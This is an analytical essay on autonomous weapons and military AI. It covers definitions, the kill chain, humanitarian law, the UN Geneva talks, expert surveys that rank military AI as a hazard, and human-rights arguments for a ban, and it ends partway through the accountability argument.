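# Autonomous weapons and military AI as a top-ranked AI hazard across disciplines

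## What military AI covers and who calls it a top hazard

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in the systems and operations of armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, includes cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis in the term, so much of it is not weaponry. Concern centres on a smaller part: weapons that pick and strike targets by themselves, software that proposes targets to commanders, and AI in the systems a state would use to order a nuclear strike.

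Human-rights advocates, arms-control scholars and researchers of global catastrophe all count some part of military AI among AI's serious dangers, although they disagree about much else in AI. They don't always mean the same part. How high experts rank military AI in surveys is a separate question.

### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular vehicle it strikes, and may not know when or where the strike will come.

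A weapon can meet this definition without AI. Landmines do, and so do the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, notes that radar-guided guns have been in service since the early 1980s and that more than twenty states have adopted the US Navy's Phalanx. A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, and neither is a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked.

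So anyone who calls autonomous weapons a new threat has to specify which ones. The ICRC finds that, apart from mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene. It is alarmed by the shift from these practices towards swarms, AI in targeting, and a wider range of targets and settings.

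A decision-support system is military software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving a person to approve them. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* cites the Israeli system "the Gospel" and the Pentagon's Project Maven as examples. Such software can draw on many sources at once and, according to the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, produce recommendations on targeting or detention within seconds. It also has more routine uses, and *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that almost any military process that relies on large amounts of mixed data could benefit.

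Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and order their use. AI here would mostly be decision support, such as programs that sort satellite and radar data for signs of a launch or lay out options for a leader who has minutes to choose. It deserves separate treatment from other decision support because leaders who believed a false warning could start a nuclear war, which would kill far more people than a drone striking the wrong lorry.

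### One attack, from detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists six steps in *What is the kill chain*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An army hunting a mobile rocket launcher near a town, for example, would follow these steps.

To *find* the launcher, a drone films the countryside, and image-recognition software flags possible launchers in more footage than any analyst could watch in time. To *fix* it means to establish its location and identity. Software can suggest both by comparing the flagged shape with intercepted radio signals and older pictures, and an officer confirms that it is a launcher and not a farm vehicle. Software can then *track* it as it moves. To *target* it, someone chooses the means of attack, and software can list which guns or drones are in range and estimate the damage each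 would do to nearby houses. The commander approves one, and a crew fires it to *engage* the launcher. To *assess* the result, software compares pictures from before and after the attack, and an analyst judges whether the launcher is out of action.

In that version software has helped at nearly every step, and a person still chose to hit this launcher. Now replace the crew's gun with a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit. The commander loads it with the launcher's profile and sends it over a stretch of countryside for two hours. The machine runs everything from finding to engaging, and the commander's decision has moved to the front of the chain, before anyone knows which vehicle will be hit, if any. (The vocabulary is a trap here. When diplomats talk about a weapon "selecting" a target they mean roughly the find and fix steps, and not the one that soldiers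 label "target".)

The ICRC concludes from that shift that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the law requires that person to judge in advance every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period. This is feasible only if the area is small, the time is short and few kinds of object could trigger the weapon. States have not settled when an attack with such a weapon begins, or whether several strikes count as one attack, as the ICRC acknowledges.

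David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. This is a good rule of thumb, but some cases are hard to classify. An officer who has a few seconds to review each recommendation formally controls every strike, but how much that approval protects anyone is an empirical question. In a network of many sensors and weapons, there may be no single machine that controls the strike. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, describes arrangements in which one node spots a candidate target, another validates it and a third strikes, with the roles shifting as circumstances change.

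### The law, and what "human control" means

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these systems, and governments say they accept that. Three of its principles come up constantly:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
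- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

How each principle applies depends on the facts at a particular moment. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective while it carries them, but usually not an hour after dropping them off.

"Human control" is the usual term for the idea that a person should understand a use of force, set limits on it and be able to stop it. Nearly everyone supports it, which is easier because the term has no fixed meaning. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) already recorded broad agreement that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but much less clarity about what those words required.

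There has been some progress since. The most detailed attempt by governments is the draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to secure it. Under the draft, users should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes, and the system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. Users should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon should have a way to destroy or disable itself.

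Because of that "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer and a tight search area could satisfy the list with nobody watching it. Other positions that also count as support for human control differ on how much control people need while the weapon is in use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that what people did earlier in the process cannot substitute for control during use, and that the machine may therefore have to run at human speed. Türkiye told the experts in September 2026 that the references to control and judgement in their text created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

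### How the Geneva talks work

Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, and the five so far include protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group took over the discussion in 2017. Its latest mandate, which ran to 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding (Palayer and Bruun, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The group reports to the member states, which decide whether to negotiate a new protocol.

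CCW states decide by consensus at every stage, which in practice means that no one votes and any single state can block a result by objecting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how draft sentences go up on a screen, a delegation objects to a word, and a weaker word replaces it, until the last objector gives way or time runs out. The review conference it covers, held in November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A consensus document therefore records roughly what the most reluctant government would tolerate, and is a poor guide to what most governments think.

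The definition of lethal autonomous weapons that experts adopted on 4 September 2026 had the backing of 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreement took more than a decade, partly because Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before discussing rules, while most others would have accepted a working description. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. The chair told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. Sari objects that, read literally, this might make a sensor part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one. He does not think such breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he cannot tell whether the governments intended it.

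States can also make rules on autonomous weapons outside the CCW talks in Geneva, which require consensus. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, includes states outside the CCW, and in 2025 opened its own talks on autonomous weapons in New York, though its resolutions are not binding. States can also negotiate a separate treaty among themselves, as they did with landmines. CCW members restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 a large majority of states, which considered those restrictions too weak, banned anti-personnel mines in a separate convention.

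### The three communities

The human-rights and humanitarian community is the most visible. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses and lobbies governments, and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, both want a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the September text reflected less progress than the talks had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC is also part of this community, but it has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions and customarily talks to all sides. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly warned in August 2026 that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

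Arms-control and security scholars study how weapons change the behaviour of states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Palayer and Bruun work, is the typical institution, and many other scholars work in university departments of law, politics and war studies. This community was relatively quick to consider military AI beyond autonomous weapons. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* dates the widening of the policy debate to 2023 and links the recent attention to decision support with the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues (2025), academics writing to the UN Secretary-General, likewise observed that a decade of debate had largely centred on autonomous weapons. Not everyone in the field is alarmed, and some want armed forces to use more AI.

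Catastrophic-risk researchers study events that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its prospects. Their best-known organization working on military AI is the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark. Academic groups include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. These researchers treat military AI as one of several risks, alongside engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, and they tend to ask how bad the worst case could get.

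The three communities overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate inquiries would be. Their members read one another's work and attend the same meetings. The ICRC and SIPRI published a joint report on human control in 2020. Project Ploughshares, the Canadian peace research institute behind *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, describes its work as both research and advocacy. Marta Bo, of the group that wrote to the Secretary-General, has also written for SIPRI, and the ICRC cites that work in its position paper, alongside a report by Human Rights Watch. At the March 2026 session of the expert group, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed side events by SIPRI and Stop Killer Robots on consecutive days.

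### Agreement on what?

People can agree that something is dangerous, agree on why, or agree on what to do about it, without agreeing on the rest.

Governments that agree an uncontrollable weapon is dangerous, or even unlawful, can still disagree about whether a treaty is needed. Many favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's version would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and would confine all others to places without civilians. Russia and the United States are among those that oppose any new binding instrument and say existing law is enough, ThePrint reported in March 2026. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus on the September text, including its language about control, but insisted that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

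States that argue from the same body of law also disagree about the remedy. In the 2024 talks that Palayer and Bruun describe, New Zealand, Pakistan, Palestine and the ICRC argued from humanitarian law that autonomous weapons should operate only where there are no civilians and should target only objects. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom also argued from humanitarian law, but they rejected such categorical limits because they said that whether an attack is lawful depends on the context.

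Groups with different aims can also support the same policy. After the November conference, Tegmark and Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, both condemned the outcome within hours, and their organisations want much the same treaty. Tegmark's organisation exists to reduce threats to humanity as a whole, and Stop Killer Robots to keep machines from deciding whom to kill.

People who agree that military AI is a top hazard may have different dangers in mind, because the term covers autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, and nuclear command and control. The ICRC's proposed treaty deals with autonomous weapons and leaves out decision-support systems. Nuclear command and control falls outside the CCW, which concerns conventional arms. Someone whose main fear is a false alarm in a nuclear command post could support the treaty and still have the same fear after every state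 ratified it.

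## How high experts rank military AI in surveys

When surveys include military AI in a list of possible harms, experts usually rate it near the top. This is some evidence of shared alarm, but it is weaker than it first appears because several of the lists group military AI with quite different dangers, and none of the main surveys compares the views of human-rights advocates, arms-control scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers.

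### When armed conflict has its own line

The clearest test is a poll conducted for the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body on AI that the Secretary-General had set up in 2023. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy polled 348 experts from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. They rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were, in each of 14 areas, that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". One area was states' intentional use of AI in armed conflict, with autonomous weapons as the example.

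In that area, 75% were concerned or very concerned. Only damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, ranked higher, at 78%. Inequality arising from control of AI followed at 74%, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors at 72%.

Armed conflict's second place shouldn't carry much weight. One percentage point here is three or four people, and even a random sample of this size (which this was not) would have a margin of error of four or five points. If we count only the "very concerned", armed conflict drops to third at 46%, behind information at 51% and inequality at 48%. The results do support placing armed conflict in a leading group of four, well above concerns such as harm to jobs or the environment.

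The overall figure also hides a regional split. The United Nations annex gives the mean score for each regional group, from which one can work out where armed conflict ranked among the 14 areas:

| Regional group | Respondents | Mean concern (1 to 5) | Rank among 14 areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 67 | 4.45 | 1st |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.43 | 1st |
| Western Europe and others | 175 | 4.03 | 3rd |
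| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.93 | 4th |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.69 | 5th |

The "others" in the Western group include the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Taken together, experts from outside that group rank armed conflict first, ahead of information integrity. The thirteen eastern Europeans, many of whom live close to the war in Ukraine, are too few to support any conclusions. The African and Latin American samples are also small, but experts in both rank armed conflict clearly ahead of everything else.

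Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas, but the gap on armed conflict was among the smallest, at 4.20 for women and 4.05 for men. As a result, armed conflict ranked first among men's concerns and fourth among women's.

One of the other 13 areas covered unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, such as people losing control of AI agents, and explicitly excluded autonomous weapons. Fewer than half of the experts were concerned about it, and it ranked second from the bottom. So the high score for armed conflict probably doesn't come from a panel full of people who fear runaway AI. The short horizon makes this slightly less certain, since someone who expects people to lose control of AI in 2040 could honestly have answered "not concerned" about the next 18 months.

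A second difficulty is that the question, taken literally, is about change. An expert who thought autonomous weapons were a modest but fast-growing problem should have given a higher score than one who thought they were already dreadful but expected no change. Most respondents probably just rated how worried they were, but there is no way to check.

The organisers invited people from their own networks to take the survey, including participants in the advisory body's 19 expert sessions, as well as others who were recommended. Three of those sessions dealt with peace and security, more than with any other subject, which may have raised the score for armed conflict somewhat.

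### When weapons share a category with malware

The most-cited newer figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. It covered 24 risks and surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. In one question, each expert selected up to three risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. "Weapons and cyberattacks" came first at 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%, disinformation and influence at 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous AI capabilities, both at 21.6%.

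About 73 experts, or 26.8% of the panel, put the weapons category in their top three. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5% of the panel, or 34 people. That is the most chance would give, because experts were free to pick fewer than three. The weapons category drew a little more than twice as many, and luck is not a plausible explanation for a difference of that size. Still, nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out of their top three, and it led power centralisation by about nine people. Saeri and colleagues describe the pattern as dispersion, not consensus.

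This is consistent with the UN poll, where 75% were concerned. On a rating scale, an expert can report being very worried about every risk, but an expert limited to three picks may leave out weapons and still think them a serious danger.

A bigger problem is that the category the 73 people chose covers much more than autonomous weapons. Its full name is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and it includes the use of AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons, and to cause mass harm with them. The definition lists lethal autonomous weapons as one example, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. An expert worried about AI-designed viruses but not about drones would pick this category, and so would a bank's security chief who worries about hackers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this breadth, saying the category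 runs from national autonomous-weapons programmes to lone actors misusing off-the-shelf tools. They illustrate why the danger would persist even with mitigation by quoting an expert who talks only about cyberattacks.

The study does not rank autonomous weapons or military AI. The definition excludes decision-support systems and AI in nuclear command and control.

Bundling also distorts the order of the list. The taxonomy combines malware with weapons but splits information concerns into several categories, two of which came third and joint fourth. If those two, disinformation and loss of consensus reality, had been a single category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have picked it, depending on how many people chose both. Any share above 26.8% would have put it first. That possibility is at least consistent with the UN poll, where information integrity was one item and came first.

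Some concern about military AI must also have been counted under other categories. "Competitive dynamics" includes states racing to deploy unsafe systems, which is close to what many security scholars mean by an AI arms race. "Dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development, and Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly fit either category. One expert raised biased "killchain decisions" in a comment on discrimination. Nobody can add these up, so it is unclear whether the bundle makes military AI look more or less important than the panel thought it was.

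The study's probability estimates share the same limitation and have others. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so at most 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they gave a 21.0% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as they are. Only dangerous capabilities scored higher, at 21.5%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12% assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

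An event counted as a "catastrophe" if it met any one of several criteria, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent. A wave of AI-written malware could qualify without killing anyone, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance that autonomous weapons will kill a million people by 2030.

The panel was also pessimistic about most of the risks, giving 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Even AI that inadvertently spreads false information got 12.8%, so 21% stands out less. Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who specialise in a danger are likely to consider it serious.

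MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, lists the experts as risk and governance staff from banks and other large companies, researchers at the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. The list includes no soldiers or humanitarian lawyers, though some may have taken part. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. If the regional pattern in the UN poll is real, a panel like this would tend to rate armed conflict lower than a more global one would.

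The study's panel also rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. MIT defines that sector as the armed forces and related establishments, so the rating concerns harm AI might do to these organizations, not harm they might cause by using it.

SIPRI's expert ratings miss military AI for a different reason, which is that they deliberately cover only civilian AI. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports how concerned experts in government, academia, civil society and industry were about misuses of AI, on a scale from 0 to 5. It covers civilian AI turned to harmful ends, such as influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons development, but not an army's own targeting software. Boulanin and colleagues chose this focus because they thought discussion of AI and international security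 had long dealt almost exclusively with military applications. Even on civilian AI, they found that experts differed on how likely and how severe the dangers were, and did not necessarily agree on which needed attention first.

### What American practitioners worry about most

Autonomous weapons came near the top, but not first, when a survey gave national security practitioners a list of specifically military dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 of the 350 practitioners invited, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience, and they included retired generals and former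 senior officials.

The first question covered AI threats to the United States in general. Adversarial misuse, with AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons given as the example, was in the top three for 72% of respondents. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. The misuse item again bundles different threats together, and it is about what enemies might do with AI.

The questions on warfare were more specific, asking respondents to rank their top three concerns about bringing AI into the military. The researchers gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The top concern was AI speeding up operational decisions until human commanders can't keep up, which 62% put in their top three. Fully autonomous lethal systems that carry out the final decision without human authorisation came second. Third was adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority,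 which is a reason to build more military AI. Respondents also worried about enemy drone swarms and about system failures that set off an unintended escalation, and none of them put "no concerns" in their top three.

The first of these concerns can arise without an autonomous weapon, for example when decision-support software leaves a commander two minutes to approve forty targets. A survey with a single item for "autonomous weapons" would therefore have missed the concern these practitioners ranked highest.

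Asked about red lines, meaning uses of AI they would rule out to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, 96% of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications. Fewer supported a ban on AI starting military actions that could trigger escalation between states (70%), on autonomous cyber operations (67%) or on autonomous operational escalation (65%). Only 56% chose lethal autonomy without human authorisation as a red line, and mass surveillance came last with 52%.

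With 111 respondents, the margin of error on the 56% would be about nine points even in a random sample, so it is unclear whether a majority of such practitioners would draw that line. The gap between 56% and 96% is far too wide to be sampling error. The respondents overwhelmingly agree about nuclear decisions but are split on autonomous weapons, even though they rank these weapons as a leading danger.

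The question's wording may account for part of the split. It was about preventing escalation or large-scale harm, and did not mention the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the dominant theme among the write-in answers was that autonomy in lethal force is itself the line that should not be crossed.

The nuclear consensus is also narrower than 96% suggests. Someone can insist that a human must order a nuclear strike and still welcome software that sorts radar data for signs of an incoming one. In their foreword to the survey, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head Philip Reiner describe roughly this arrangement, in which policy has kept launch decisions away from AI while AI moves into the underlying sensing, warning and decision-support systems. The near-unanimous answer is therefore about a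 step that policy already rules out. On the still-open question of whether to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, opinion was negative on balance, and the outcome respondents feared most was an accident, not a deliberate act by an enemy. Only people with relevant expertise filled in that section, so its answers represent fewer than the full 111.

Most of the same respondents also saw opportunities for AI in the armed forces. Cyber defence and network resilience were seen as a leading opportunity by 73%, and intelligence analysis by 61%. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity. While 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, the largest group, 32%, said they didn't know how it would reshape conflict in general. Among diplomatic risks, the absence of international norms for military AI worried respondents most.

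All respondents were based in the United States, and the organisers recruited them through professional networks and referrals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that such a sample may overrepresent people who already think AI is an important policy issue. They also kept the answer options in a fixed order, which can favour items near the top of a list. These limitations are reasons not to give much weight to small differences in rank, but they don't undermine the main pattern on red lines, where the differences are large.

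### Concern that nobody prompted

All the figures so far come from people who had just read the words "armed conflict", "weapons" or "lethal" on a form. It is easier to tick "very concerned" next to something that sounds frightening than to bring it up unprompted.

A University College London survey of AI researchers suggests that few of them think first of weapons. The analysis of its 3,718 open answers produced no separate category for weapons. Some answers may still have mentioned them, since a coder could reasonably file "killer drones" under a broader heading such as misuse. But if many researchers had thought first of weapons, one would expect a separate category.

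Respondents to the UN poll could also write in which groups or societies they particularly feared AI would harm. The United Nations singles out marginalised communities, the global South, children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs are easy to automate. Some respondents wrote "people in armed conflict", but too few for the group to make that list, even though three-quarters of the panel had said they were concerned about AI in war. The comparison is imperfect because this question was about victims and the other was about dangers. A respondent thinking of drone strikes in the Sahel might well have written "the global South".

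In their written answers on gaps in the national-security community's understanding of AI, the American practitioners mostly discussed the pace of change and the lack of technical expertise in government. Autonomous weapons were one of several specific threats that only a few respondents raised. One respondent wanted the United States to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and predicted that such weapons would worsen the drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine.

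Prompted and unprompted answers may differ because the ratings exaggerate experts' concern about military AI, which they agree is bad when reminded of it but otherwise seldom think about. The open answers may also understate that concern, because AI researchers asked about AI think of the chatbots and image generators they know and regard weapons as outside their field. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. In either case, a high rating doesn't show that experts think about a danger without being prompted.

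Some well-known surveys did not ask experts about military AI. The 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues is often cited in debates about AI risk. Its list of worrying scenarios included dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. It had no separate item on autonomous weapons or the use of AI by armed forces, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers rank military AI high or low. Saeri and colleagues class it with surveys that measured the risk from AI as a whole and did not systematically compare individual risks.

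In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and asked about weapons as a matter of professional ethics. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected much less to other military work, and least of all to logistics software. This is good evidence that people who build AI distinguish sharply between autonomous weapons and military AI in general, which later surveys group together in broad categories. It is weaker evidence about danger, since someone can refuse to build something they think is wrong without considering it one of the world's worst threats. The survey also predates ChatGPT and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and opinions may have moved in either direction since.

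### Whether the three communities agree

None of these surveys reports separate results for human-rights advocates, arms-control scholars and catastrophic-risk researchers. The closest comparison is in the UN poll, which separates the 127 respondents with technical expertise in training or developing AI from the 221 without it. On armed conflict, the two groups differed by less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, so technical experts shared the concern of lawyers and diplomats about military AI. The poll cannot show whether the three communities differ from one another, because most members of all three would fall in the group without technical expertise.

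The UN office also asked about affiliation. Roughly half of its respondents were in academia and about a third in civil society, but the annex gives no ratings for these groups. Such ratings wouldn't separate the views of arms-control specialists from those of catastrophic-risk researchers anyway, because Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute would both count as civil society, and a university may employ both kinds of researcher. The employer categories in the Delphi study have the same problem. The American survey can't be used for this comparison either, because almost all of the people it was sent to came from one professional community.

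A proper test would send the same questionnaire to a sample from each community. It would start with an open question, then list autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and nuclear command and control as separate items alongside the other dangers of AI. Until someone runs this test, the claim that the three communities agree is an inference from panels of different people, who answered different questions in different years, and from public statements by organisations in each community.

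## The human-rights and humanitarian-law case

The human-rights community began its public case against autonomous weapons in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic released *Losing Humanity*, which urged governments to ban such weapons before anyone had built them. In April 2013 the United Nations (2013) published a report by Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He made a milder request, that states suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on a framework. States debated his report that May, their first discussion of the subject in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The ICRC adopted its current position in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again with the Harvard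 clinic, is the fullest statement of the case. Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded and which now has 270 member groups, makes the same treaty demands, so its support does not add a separate argument.

Five arguments recur in these documents. Only some depend on machines being bad at choosing targets, and those arguments weaken as machines get better at it.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity concerns how a person is killed, regardless of the result. It applies to enemy soldiers who are lawful targets as well as to civilians.

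1. Every human life has its own worth, and to kill a person without taking that worth into account violates the person's dignity.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth, and what its loss means, can take it into account.
3. A machine has no such understanding.
4. So a machine that selects and kills a person violates that person's dignity, even if the person was a lawful target.

Human Rights Watch supports the third premise by pointing out that a machine has never suffered, cannot die and feels no compassion that might make it hold back. The engineers understood the value of life, but they wrote the target profile long before the attack and with nobody in particular in mind. Heyns called the question an "overriding consideration" because if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of technical skill can make it right.

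An obvious objection is that an artillery shell doesn't understand anything either. Gunners often shell a trench without knowing who is in it, and few people think this alone violates the dignity of the soldiers there. The usual reply is that someone chose to hit that trench at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither the target nor the moment, and the ICRC says this creates legal difficulties that are absent or less serious with weapons aimed at a chosen target. Heyns argues that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost.

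This reply only partly works. The ICRC itself insists that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and an officer who sends one over a battlefield may think as hard about it as any gunner. The officer may therefore satisfy dignity if it only requires someone to deliberate about the attack as a whole. A stricter requirement to consider each victim individually would rule out the gunner's attack too.

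A defender of the argument needs a standard somewhere in between, and can find one in a passing qualification by Heyns, who says that delegating the decision rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A rifleman with an enemy in his sights can decide not to fire, and some do, but a gunner shelling a trench has no such opportunity. On this reading, a machine that hunts individuals removes a chance of mercy that was mostly absent already when a machine replaces a barrage. Heyns makes a related point that the law sets a minimum, which soldiers sometimes exceed but an army of machines built to meet it never would.

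Anyone who treats dignity as overriding must accept that more people may die as a result. Heyns assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would save lives on average, and still thinks the dignity objection could be decisive. But the people the weapons would have saved have dignity too. The closest he comes to answering this is to say that fewer deaths in each war could still mean more deaths overall, if leaders who risk none of their own soldiers go to war more readily. That may be right, but the objection then rests on a prediction about casualties rather than on dignity.

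### Judgement in context

The argument from legal judgement starts from the rules on distinction and proportionality.

1. The law requires attackers to judge whether a target is protected, and whether the civilian harm they expect is excessive.
2. Those judgements depend on context and values, and nobody can reduce them to a formula.
3. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its stored profile, and its user does not know in advance who or what that will be.
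4. So nobody properly makes the judgement the law requires.

Surrender is the clearest example. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness. According to the ICRC, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoulder it and fire. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy for help.

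Civilians raise the same difficulty. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so, but one who steals them for personal gain is not, and the two thefts could look identical from the air.

Proportionality is harder still, because the harm depends on who is near the target at the time of the strike, and the military value of destroying the target changes as the battle develops. The ICRC says commanders should also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects on a city of damage to its essential infrastructure. Lawyers apply the standard of a "reasonable military commander", and Heyns doubted that programmers could translate that standard into software.

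An engineer would object that these are hard problems, and that AI keeps solving hard problems. The weakest claim in the Human Rights Watch report is that it is "implausible" that machines could ever make these judgements. This is a prediction about technology with no time limit, and similar predictions about AI have a poor record. Heyns was more careful in 2013. He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He also took seriously the claim that machines could obey the law better than frightened soldiers do, which is now central to the case against a ban.

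The ICRC makes a version of the argument that does not depend on prediction. It holds that the law of war places its duties on people, in particular on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can carry out technical tasks, but a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful and cannot pass that duty to a machine, however capable it is.

Critics can reply that a commander makes a human judgement by concluding from good test results that a weapon reliably recognises surrender. The ICRC would more or less agree for some targets. A commander can decide in advance that any enemy submarine in a given stretch of sea is a lawful target, because submarines don't become civilian during a patrol. But people's status can change, sometimes within seconds, so no commander can decide in advance whether the people a weapon encounters will have surrendered. The argument is therefore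 strong against weapons that target people but gives little support to a ban on all autonomous weapons.

### Who answers for an unlawful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the argument from accountability in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article that both Heyns and Human Rights Watch draw on.

1. It is acceptable to use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the unlawful deaths it causes.
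2. It is unfair to blame people for something they did not intend and could not foresee or prevent.
3. When an autonomous weapon strikes an unforeseeable target, its commander, programmer and maker are all in that position.
4. Punishing the machine would be meaningless.
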